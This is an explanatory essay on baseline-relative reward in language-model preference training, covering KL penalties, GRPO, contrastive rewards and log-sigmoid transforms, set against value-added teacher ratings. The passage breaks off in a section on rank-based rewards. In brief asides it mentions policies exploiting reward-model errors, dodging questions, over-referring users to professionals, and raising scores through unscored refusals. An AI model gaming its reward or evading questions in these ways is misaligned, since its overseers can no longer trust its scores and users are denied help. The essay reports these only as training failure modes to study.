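# Rewarding improvement over a baseline, and what value-added teacher assessment teaches about it

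## How gains over an expected result are scored in model training and in schools

Baseline-relative scoring rates a result by how far it is above or below an expected result. A pupil with 60 marks out of 100 has done well if similar pupils usually get 50, and badly if they usually get 70. Developers of language models use this kind of scoring when they train a model on human preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. School authorities, mostly in the United States, have used it since the 1990s to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores, a practice called value-added assessment.

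### Training a language model on preferences

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This makes it a policy in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and being scored on the results. A new model mostly continues text in the style of the web pages it was trained on, so developers first fine-tune it on sample questions and answers. Preference training comes next. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation.

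The preferences come from paired comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human annotator picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number, has to turn many such choices into scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

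probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that one could add a constant to every score on a prompt, and a different constant on the next prompt, without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons. So a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1.

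Policy optimisation comes next. The training program draws a prompt, samples a response from the policy, gets its score from the reward model and adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then it does the same with other prompts, many thousands of times. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and the policy can drift toward text on which its scores mean little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. That copy is the reference policy, and the charge is the KL penalty (for the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). The policy now has to maximise

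average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The KL term averages, over the trained policy's responses, the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Suppose only two responses exist and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance. A trained policy that picks one of them nine times out of ten has a KL divergence of about 0.37. With β set to 0.1, this lowers its reward by about 0.04 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase its reward.

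For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Lambert treats this as a separate, newer kind of training now used alongside preference training. The optimisation step is much the same either way, and pass/fail rewards make the baseline arithmetic easier to follow.

### From a score to a gain

Knowing that a response scored 0.7 does not settle whether the policy should produce more like it. As *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the difficulty, 0.7 might be a triumph on a brutal question or a fumble on an easy one. The baseline supplies the missing comparison. Let b(x) be the average reward that the reference policy earns on prompt x:

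b(x) = average of r(x, y) over responses y from the reference policy

gain = r(x, y) − b(x)

A response that scores 0.7 has a gain of 0.3 if the reference policy averages 0.4 on the prompt, and a gain of −0.2 if it averages 0.9. Under a pass/fail reward, b(x) is the reference policy's success rate. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores cancels out of the gain because it appears in both r(x, y) and b(x).

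The reference policy can serve two separate purposes in training. Its probabilities are used to calculate the KL penalty, which depends on how much more or less likely each response has become. Its rewards can also set the baseline, so that a response's gain depends on how much better it scored than the reference policy. A policy that rewords all its answers without improving any of them has an average gain of about zero but may still incur a large KL penalty.

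### Four baselines that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the word "baseline" for several quantities, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The *frozen reference policy's average* is the b(x) just defined. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, computed it before reinforcement learning began. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned starting model, scored them with the reward model and stored the mean. During training, they subtracted the stored mean from the reward for each new response and called the result a contrastive reward. The baseline for a given prompt stays the same however much the policy improves.

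The *current policy's own average* is the average reward the policy would currently get on the prompt, so it rises as the policy improves. Reinforcement learning researchers call the gain over this baseline the advantage. A survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, defines it as the expected return from a particular choice minus the policy's average return from the same position. Nobody knows that average exactly, so the older algorithm PPO estimates it with a second network, the critic, which developers train alongside the policy to predict rewards. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls its training unstable and resource-intensive.

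The *average reward of a group of responses* to the same prompt can serve as the baseline without a critic. The algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward; the original version also divides by the group's spread. *Le Critique* (2026) describes such methods as estimating the difficulty of a prompt from several attempts at it. GRPO includes the response being assessed in the mean, while a similar method, RLOO, averages only the others. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that with G responses in a group, the leave-one-out gain is always G/(G − 1) times the gain over the full group mean. The difference matters little because developers can absorb this constant into the size of the training step.

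A *fixed comparison response* is a single text or chosen standard for each prompt. To train a model to be harmless, Wang and colleagues compared each response with a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A stock refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness training they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of those responses' rewards. This standard also comes from a frozen reference policy, but it is a high percentile rather than the average, so an ordinary response from the starting model falls short of it.

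Comparison with a single text is now also used to score long reports. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to search the web and write up what they find. For each open-ended task, a language model first wrote one reference report. A judge model then scored the trained model's report and the reference side by side. The final score was the new report's score divided by the sum of the two, so anything above 0.5 beat the reference. The other methods use a difference instead of a ratio. The developers converted the final score into a few reward levels and passed those to a GRPO-style algorithm, so training compared each report first with a fixed reference and then with the model's other reports on the same task.

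An invented example shows how much the four can differ. On one pass/fail prompt, the reference policy succeeds 50% of the time, and the current policy, after training, succeeds 80% of the time. In a group of four sampled responses, three are correct. The fixed comparison response also happens to be correct.

| Baseline | Its value here | Gain of a correct response | Gain of a wrong response | Does it move during training? |
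|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference policy's average | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | No |
| Current policy's own average | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | Yes, with the policy |
| Group mean, all four responses | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | Yes, with each new group |
| Mean of the other three responses | 0.67 or 1.00 | +0.33 | −1.00 | Yes, with each new group |
| Fixed comparison response | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | No |

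### Value-added models in schools

Schools began using baselines because of a dispute about fairness. By the early 2000s almost every American state judged schools by test results. *Evaluating Value-Added Models for Teacher Accountability* (McCaffrey, Lockwood and colleagues, 2003) describes the two common methods. Some states compared this year's pupils in a grade with last year's pupils in the same grade. Others counted the share of pupils who reached a set level, which the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made national policy. Neither method follows the same children from year to year, and both mix the effect of teaching with the strong effect of family background.

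Corcoran (2010), in *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores?*, imagines a district that must lay off one of two fourth-grade teachers. Mrs. Appleton's pupils average 42 on the mathematics test and Mr. Johnson's average 75. But Mr. Johnson's pupils may have had more help at home, or a better teacher in third grade. Since the previous year's test, Mrs. Appleton's class has gained ten points and Mr. Johnson's only four, so ranking the teachers by gains reverses their order. The ten-point gain is still not Mrs. Appleton's value-added, which in theory is only the part of her pupils' progress that nothing else accounts for. A family upheaval or one disruptive classmate can also change a year's progress.

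Statisticians estimate it with a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others. In the version that Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, take as standard, it reads

score this year = β₀ + β₁ × (score last year) + β₂ × (pupil characteristics) + β₃ × (class and school characteristics) + teacher term + error

The pupil characteristics usually include eligibility for free school meals, special-education status and whether the child is still learning English. Most of the equation's predictive power comes from last year's score, which is a rough proxy for everything that had shaped the pupil up to that point, including ability, home and earlier teachers. The teacher term is the average amount by which a teacher's pupils score above or below what the rest of the equation predicts.

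Melissa, one of Corcoran's imaginary pupils, scored 35 in third grade, has a learning disability and comes from a low-income family. Children with her history and circumstances average 39 on the fourth-grade test. She scores 42, a difference of +3. The mean of these differences across the class is her teacher Mr. Johnson's value-added for the year. Some models predict every pupil's score first and then average the differences by teacher, while others estimate everything at once.

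The simpler *gain-score* model fixes β₁ at 1. Last year's score can then move to the left-hand side of the equation, and the model explains the plain change from one test to the next. Melissa's plain change is 7 points, against 3 points over her prediction. When researchers let the data determine β₁, Koedel and colleagues report, it usually comes out between 0.6 and 0.8. Of two otherwise similar pupils who stood ten points apart last year, such a model expects a gap of six to eight points this year, whereas the gain-score model expects the full ten. (Points are a convenience here. Third- and fourth-grade tests seldom share a scale, and most models first convert scores into distances from the average for the grade.)

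*Student growth percentiles* measure progress by rank instead of points. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016) describes the method alongside the standard equation. It uses quantile regression to estimate the range of later scores for pupils with a given test history, then finds the pupil's place in that range. A growth percentile of 70 means that the pupil did better than 70% of pupils with similar earlier scores. A teacher's rating is commonly the median percentile of the class. The basic model uses only earlier test scores and does not adjust for poverty or other background factors.

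The term "value-added" comes from economics, where it means the amount that each stage of production adds to a product's value. Economists were estimating differences between teachers in the 1970s, but the statistician William Sanders turned the idea into a statewide system. His Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System has produced estimates for individual teachers in grades four to eight since 1996. Dallas built its own version, but few other places did at first, partly because the method needs records that link each child to a teacher year after year.

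That changed in 2009, when the Obama administration opened Race to the Top, a $4 billion competition among states for federal grants. Applications were scored out of 500 points, and by Corcoran's account at least 70 of them depended on tying teacher evaluation to pupils' test results. A 2014 count found that 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted growth or value-added measures of teachers and had at least begun to use them. The federal pressure lasted until 2015, when Congress replaced No Child Left Behind.

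### Three prompts and three pupils

One example can illustrate both systems. In model training, three prompts have a pass/fail reward, and the reference policy succeeds 95% of the time on the easy prompt, 50% on the medium one and 5% on the hard one. In schools, a value-added model predicts that three pupils will score 95, 50 and 5 on a test marked out of 100.

| Prompt | b(x) | Gain if correct | Gain if wrong | Pupil's predicted score | Range of possible gains |
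|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 | 95 | −95 to +5 |
| Middling | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 50 | −50 to +50 |
| Hard | 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.05 | 5 | −5 to +95 |

A policy that performs the same as the reference policy has an average gain of zero on every row. On the easy prompt, for instance, 95 gains of 0.05 cancel five losses of 0.95. Similarly, a teacher whose pupils all score as predicted has a value-added score of zero, whichever of the three pupils are in the class.

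In this comparison, the policy corresponds to the teacher, the prompt to the pupil, and the reference policy's average to the predicted score, but the match is imperfect. The policy also does the pupil's work, because it writes the response that the reward model or checker scores, while a teacher does not sit the test. A prompt is a fixed string of text, without a pupil's home life or memory of the previous year. The developer also chooses which prompts the policy sees, and can run the reference policy on any of them many times to measure b(x) as closely as the budget allows.

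Nobody can rerun Melissa's fourth-grade year with a different teacher, so her predicted 39 is inferred from children with similar records. Most of them had other teachers, and the prediction therefore reflects how those teachers performed. In model training, the baseline comes from one frozen reference policy, whose average does not depend on how any other model performs. The training program also changes the policy's parameters directly, within the same run, whereas a teacher learns of a rating months after the test and then decides what, if anything, to do about it.

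## When subtracting a baseline changes no incentive

In the three-prompt example, a correct answer has a gain of 0.95 on the hard prompt and only 0.05 on the easy one. Training on gains still does not push a policy toward hard problems, because wrong answers have gains too. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises the gain from −0.05 to +0.95 on the hard prompt and from −0.95 to +0.05 on the easy one. Both increases are exactly one point, the same as under the raw pass/fail reward.

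The general argument is short. Averaged over prompts and responses,

average gain = average reward − average of b(x)

As long as b(x) depends only on the prompt, the policy affects only the first term on the right. So the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest average gain, and the difference between any two policies is the same on both measures. Suppose one policy raises the success rate on the easy prompt from 95% to 100%, and another raises it on the hard prompt from 5% to 10%. Both policies raise the average reward over the three prompts from 0.500 to 0.517, and the average gain from 0 to 0.017.

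### The policy gradient

However, training takes many small steps, each of which the program estimates from sampled responses, rather than comparing finished policies. The baseline has to cancel out of those steps as well.

The best direction for a small step is the gradient of the average reward. The survey by Shen and colleagues derives a form of it that a program can estimate from samples. For one prompt, it is

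average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), over responses y from the policy π

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the log-probability of response y rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting a baseline from the reward takes away this extra term:

b(x) × average of ∇ log π(y | x)

The baseline is the same for every response, so it factors out of the average, leaving the average of ∇ log π(y | x), which is zero. Averaging weights each response by its probability π(y | x), and π × ∇ log π = ∇π, so the average is the gradient of the sum of all the responses' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Intuitively, a policy cannot make every response to a prompt more likely at once, so an equal bonus for all of them has no effect on its choices.

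In the pass/fail case, let p be the chance of a correct response, and let the only parameter be the log-odds of being correct, log(p/(1 − p)). Increasing this parameter raises the log-probability of a correct response at the rate 1 − p and lowers that of a wrong response at the rate p. The push from a sampled response is its reward or gain multiplied by 1 − p if it is correct and by −p if it is wrong. At the start of training, when the policy still matches the reference policy, the pushes are as follows.

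| Prompt | Raw reward: push if correct / if wrong | Gain: push if correct / if wrong | Average push, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (95% correct) | 0.05 / 0 | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Medium (50% correct) | 0.50 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hard (5% correct) | 0.95 / 0 | 0.9025 / 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

On the easy prompt, for instance, 95% of 0.0025 plus 5% of 0.9025 is 0.0475. With or without a baseline, the medium prompt gets the strongest push because its outcome is the least certain.

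In a real language model, prompts share parameters, so a step that improves an answer about chemistry also changes answers about poetry. A baseline on one prompt still has no effect on the others, however large it is, because the probabilities of the responses to each prompt add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. This makes the baseline term zero for every parameter, and the sum over many prompts is also zero. The reward term does affect other prompts, but equally with and without a baseline.

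### The optimum under a KL penalty

The baseline also drops out when training includes a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive it, one first moves the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximises the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and combining the logarithms turns this into

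β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward r(x, y) multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/β), so the factor cancels. With β = 0.5, for example, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4. The optimal success rates are then 99.3% on the easy prompt, 88.1% on the medium one and 28.0% on the hard one. Subtracting the baseline leaves these rates unchanged because correct and wrong answers are still one point apart.

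This solution requires a policy that can represent any probability distribution. A more limited policy may be unable to match it, but the baseline still only subtracts a constant from the objective, so the best achievable policy stays the same.

### Scores from different prompts are not comparable

Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so many reward functions fit the same human choices equally well. Rafailov and colleagues call these reward functions equivalent and prove that they all have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty, which follows from the cancellation just shown. The constants stay undetermined even when annotators rank several responses instead of choosing between two.

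More data of the same kind would not determine the overall level of reward on each prompt, because nobody compares answers to different prompts. A trained reward model does return definite numbers, but that level is a by-product of how the network was set up and how it generalises.

An arbitrary constant added to every reward on a prompt doesn't affect policy training, which responds only to differences within a prompt, but it can mislead people who read the scores. A developer who looks for a model's weak spots by listing the prompts with the lowest average reward may instead find the prompts with the lowest constants. Subtracting b(x) solves this problem because it makes each score relative to the reference policy's performance on the same prompt, and it leaves the policy's incentives unchanged.

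### Did contrastive rewards encourage improvement?

Shen and colleagues made a stronger claim for their contrastive rewards, which subtract the stored average of the reference policy's rewards. Among other benefits, they wrote, the method would "encourage improvement over baselines". Their argument rests on a theorem about pass/fail rewards, simplified to a single baseline response. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model passes a bad response and c₁ the chance that it fails a good one. The theorem states that

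average gain = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(the two rewards differ) × (2 × P(response is truly good) − 1)

The researchers interpret the middle factor as encouragement to write answers that differ substantially from the baseline answer.

That does not follow, because an incentive is the change in average reward when the policy changes, and the formula gives only the size of the average. The average raw reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(response is truly good). Subtracting a number that the policy cannot affect leaves the value of each additional good response at 1 − c₀ − c₁. The formula also fails when the reward model is perfect and the policy is identical to the starting model, with both models giving good responses 80% of the time. The average gain must then be zero, but the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.19, so the theorem cannot hold in general as stated.

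The experiments are harder to dismiss. The team fine-tuned Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, trained a reward model from the fine-tuned model, and ran PPO with a KL penalty, once with ordinary rewards and once with contrastive ones. GPT-4 compared the two resulting models' responses in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Three people voted on the ties, so the "human" results below also include GPT-4's consistent verdicts.

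| Task | Human and GPT-4: contrastive wins / ties / losses against PPO (%) | GPT-4 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| Safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

The first three rows use about 100 prompts each, and the reporting is careless in places. The human figures for summaries sum to 103%, and the paper gives different figures for helpfulness elsewhere (48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5). Contrastive rewards still did better in all eight comparisons, though the margin is uncertain. When the team used two public reward models to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, one preferred the contrastive model 54.4% of the time and the other 77.2%.

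### What else could explain the gains

If subtracting the baseline gives the policy no new incentive, something else must have helped. Lower variance is the obvious candidate, since a noisy gradient estimate wastes steps. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing variance as the whole purpose of a baseline. The contrastive-reward results fit that account to some extent. On summaries, the lead over PPO (wins minus losses) was 3 points with one stored response per prompt, 15 with three and 28 with five. A baseline computed from one response is a poor estimate, but it still depends only on the prompt, so its errors add noise to the steps without changing their average direction.

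Subtracting the average does not always reduce noise. In the table of pushes, it removes the noise on the medium prompt completely by making the two pushes equal, but on the easy prompt it replaces pushes of 0.05 and 0 with much more uneven ones of 0.0025 and 0.9025. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the average reward is a convenient choice, and that the baseline that minimizes variance also depends on how strongly each response moves the parameters.

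Ordinary PPO already subtracts a baseline, which is its critic's prediction of the reward. If that prediction were perfect, subtracting b(x) first would not even change the noise, because the critic would learn to predict the reward minus b(x), and b(x) would cancel. Real critics are much less accurate. In tests on reasoning problems, *VinePPO* (2024) found that the accuracy of PPO's critic started low and slowly rose to 65%, while estimates from fresh samples reached 70–90% throughout. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that an undertrained critic's estimates amount to the group average plus error. A stored baseline would leave the critic much less to learn. At the start of training, the policy's average gain over that baseline is zero on every prompt, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere is already correct.

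The third candidate is a change that Shen and colleagues made alongside the subtraction. They dropped PPO's usual division of rewards by their running standard deviation, which had been shrinking the rewards as training went on. They then multiplied each gain by

λ = running mean of raw rewards / running mean of gains

to bring gains back to the scale of raw rewards. This step is not neutral. If raw rewards average 2 and gains average 0.2, λ is 10. Unless the KL charge grows too, the penalty becomes in effect ten times weaker and the policy can move much further from the reference policy. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores also comes back. Adding 100 to every raw score leaves the gains unchanged but raises λ from 10 to 510.

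Wang and colleagues tested the subtraction by itself, which the contrastive-reward comparison does not do. Their full method also passes the gain through a log-sigmoid curve, so they trained a version without the curve to see which part mattered. They used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, helpfulness data and PPO, with their 85th-percentile standard as the baseline. Subtraction alone performed the same as raw rewards, which they attribute to the cancellation in the KL optimum. The test covered only one task and one model. It also ran for 20,000 steps, long enough for training to converge, so a noisier method had time to catch up and the test could have missed a benefit from lower variance. Still, the result matches the algebra, and the rescaling and the weak critic seem to explain the contrastive-reward gains better than any new incentive to improve.

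### Where a neutral baseline can still affect learning

The proof is about average steps, but a real run takes a limited number of noisy ones. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this can matter on a toy problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines with equal variance, set 0.5 above and 0.5 below the variance-minimising value. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best option, while some with the lower one settled on the second best. A low baseline makes nearly every reward look like a gain, so the program reinforces whatever it samples first. On a two-option problem with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse option, depending on the step size.

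These experiments used natural policy gradient, an algorithm that takes especially large steps toward rarely sampled options. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that the average-reward baseline helps this algorithm by making its updates less aggressive, rather than by lowering their variance. The danger may be smaller with the ordinary policy gradient, for which Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result. With either algorithm, the baseline does not change which option is best, only the chance that a particular run finds it.

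The proof also requires the responses to come from the policy being updated. Developers often save time by training on responses from a slightly older version. Suppose the older version answers the medium prompt correctly 50% of the time and the current policy 80%. The average of ∇ log π over the older version's responses is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3 instead of zero. The average push is 0.10 without a baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, while fresh responses would give 0.16 in both cases.

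The baseline's expected contribution to the gradient returns to zero if each response is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. But this weight is a product of one ratio per step, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the text, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) points out. The paper shows that without such weights the baseline affects what the policy learns, and that shifting it by a constant can make training more cautious about responses that are rare in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that caps the weights, where a negative baseline works like a mild KL penalty.

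### The same arithmetic in a teacher's pay

Suppose a district pays teachers a bonus of $20 for every point by which a pupil beats the prediction. If a teacher's extra help raises a pupil's score by three points, the teacher earns $60 more, whether the prediction was 95, 50 or 5. A bonus of $20 for every raw point would also have paid $60 more. The prediction changes the size of the bonus, but not the reward for extra help.

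The size of the bonus matters for fairness. If the three pupils in the earlier example score exactly as predicted, the raw scheme pays the teacher $1,900 for the strongest and $100 for the weakest, though the teacher has done nothing to deserve the difference. The gain scheme pays nothing for either. The size of the bonus also affects which pupils teachers want. Every teacher wants the strongest pupil under the raw scheme, but has no reason to prefer one pupil over another under the gain scheme, provided the predictions are accurate. If teachers know something that the model leaves out, such as that a child has just started with a private tutor, they will want the pupils who are likely to beat their predictions.

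Under either scheme, teachers spend their time wherever an hour adds the most points. If an hour would raise the strongest pupil by three points and the weakest by one, a value-added bonus still rewards spending it on the strongest. A district that wants more attention for weak pupils has to pay more per point for them. A developer who wants more progress on hard prompts has to give those prompts more weight or include more of them, since changing the baseline won't help. Teachers can also respond to the overall level of pay by moving to another school or leaving the profession, but a policy has no such choice, so the level of its reward has no effect on it.

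### Conditions

For both teachers and policies, the result depends on six conditions.

- The reward has to be proportional to the gain. A prize for finishing in the top fifth of teachers pays for the point that takes a teacher over the line and for no other point.
- The score needs room to move. A pupil who would get full marks anyway cannot show any improvement. In model training, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient on a prompt becomes very small when the rewards for different responses hardly vary.
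- Nobody may use the baseline to select cases. If a developer drops every prompt on which the reference policy succeeds more than 90% of the time, the easy prompt disappears from training, and so does any incentive to improve on it.
- The baseline must not depend on the scored party's own past results. If a good year raises the next prediction, each point earned now costs the teacher something later.
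- The response must not affect the baseline used to score it. Counting a response toward its own group's mean is harmless, because it only shrinks all gains by the same factor. It would be less harmless if a judge who reads a report next to a reference text marked the reference down because of something in the report.
- The scored party must have no say in which cases count. A teacher who can get weak pupils excused from the test can raise the average gain without teaching anybody anything, and so can a policy whose refusals go unscored.

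## When the reward is not proportional to the gain

A baseline leaves incentives unchanged only while every extra point of gain earns the same extra reward. Suppose a developer first passes the gain through a curve f:

reward = f( r(x, y) − b(x) )

A small improvement to a response now raises its reward in proportion to the slope of f at that response's gain. The gain depends on the baseline, so moving the baseline changes how much the same improvement adds to the reward.

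Suppose two responses to one prompt score 1 and 3. Under raw rewards with β = 1, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by e², or about 7.4, whatever the baseline. If f is instead the logarithm of the sigmoid σ, which Wang and colleagues use, the factor depends on the baseline. It is 6.6 with a baseline of 5, which neither response reaches, 2.7 with a baseline of 2, and 1.1 with a baseline of −1, which both responses easily exceed.

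Developers have also tried pass marks and ranks. The table below shows the slope (the extra reward per extra point) under each rule. The settings are invented. The pass mark is a steep sigmoid rather than a strict cut-off, and the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point.

| Gain over the baseline | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Softened pass mark | Rank among reference responses |
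|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| +4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

The log-sigmoid reward rises at almost its maximum rate when a poor response improves, but very little when an excellent one does. Pass marks and ranks reward improvements near the baseline and give little or no reward for those at either extreme.

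### The log-sigmoid of the gain

Wang and colleagues' reward is

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the score of a comparison response. They derive this curve from a definition of success. Call a response good if annotators would prefer it to the comparison response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref). A reasonable aim for training is a policy that multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by the chance that the response is good. With β = 1, the KL optimum multiplies that probability by exp(reward), so the two agree if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being good.

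Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the comparison text 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. In Bradley-Terry scores these are leads of 4.6 and 6.9 points, a gap of 2.3. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the two factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. If the comparison text is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can detect it reliably.

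They tested the method on Anthropic's human preference data for conversations, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a small reward model and the other half to train the PaLM 2 policy with PPO. For r_ref they used the 85th percentile for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness, as described earlier. They trained policies on raw and transformed rewards at several strengths of the KL penalty.

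Two other models served as judges. One was a larger reward model fitted to the same human preferences. It counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 that compared each response directly with one from the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that transformed rewards had higher win rates under both judges at every KL distance they plotted. The result also held at other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge used no percentile at all, so it does not depend on testing at the same percentile the method aims at in training. A bigger limitation is that no people rated the responses.

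The distribution of rewards changed as expected from the slopes. At roughly equal KL distance, the policy trained on transformed rewards produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Having fewer very high scores may not be a drawback, because a policy often reaches them by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Under raw rewards, the helpfulness policy increasingly wrote its answers as lists, and the harmlessness policy kept telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both patterns were much less common under transformed rewards. The researchers counted them with simple rules, such as a search for profession words, so the counts also include lists and referrals that suited the question.

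As the previous section described, subtracting the baseline without applying the curve performed the same as raw rewards. Applying the curve without a prompt-specific baseline did worse than raw rewards, because Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant is harmless while rewards stay linear, but it changes the slope once the curve is applied. Suppose it adds 6 to every score on one prompt and subtracts 6 on another. For a response that would otherwise score zero, the curve's slope is then 0.0025 on the first prompt and 0.9975 on the second, so the same small improvement is worth about 400 times as much on the second. Subtracting the baseline, r_ref(x), removes the constant.

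Choosing r_ref still takes judgement. If it is too low, the reward flattens before the responses are any good, and if it is too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve, which amounts to training on raw rewards. Wang and colleagues recommend a score that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

### Adding up several gains

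The curve also matters when a developer wants a policy to be both helpful and harmless, and adds the two rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the comparison text on each property, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the very high score makes up for the poor one. The sum of log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced response. If judgements of the two properties are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good in both respects. That chance is 81% for the balanced response and about 45% for the other.

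When Wang and colleagues trained on both properties, this sum beat every weighting of the raw rewards they tried, from 10% to 90% helpfulness. It was already ahead at low KL distances, where the policy has had little opportunity to exploit the reward model, so at least part of the advantage seems to come from how the curve combines the two properties.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) took a similar curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. Their best version doubles the slope of the reward below a threshold and uses log(1 + gain) above it, so the slope falls to 1/3 at two points above the threshold and 1/5 at four. They used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and applied the curve only to the harmlessness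 reward, to which they added the raw helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a larger Gemma model rated the resulting policy more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%.

Most of the gain came from the steeper slope below the threshold. Restoring the ordinary slope there reduced harmlessness slightly and helpfulness sharply, because the policy started dodging questions. Removing the flattening above the threshold made only small differences. But the comparison policy was trained on an equal-weight sum, and doubling the slope on poor responses also gives harmlessness more weight overall. A plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain.

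Their threshold was zero on every prompt, the setting that failed for Wang and colleagues. The milder curve may explain why it worked here. Four points above the threshold, the reward still rises at a fifth of the ordinary rate, compared with a fiftieth for the log-sigmoid, so a badly placed threshold does less harm.

### Rank among the reference policy's responses

A developer can also replace the score with a rank:

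C(x, y) = share of the reference policy's responses to x that score below y, counting ties as half

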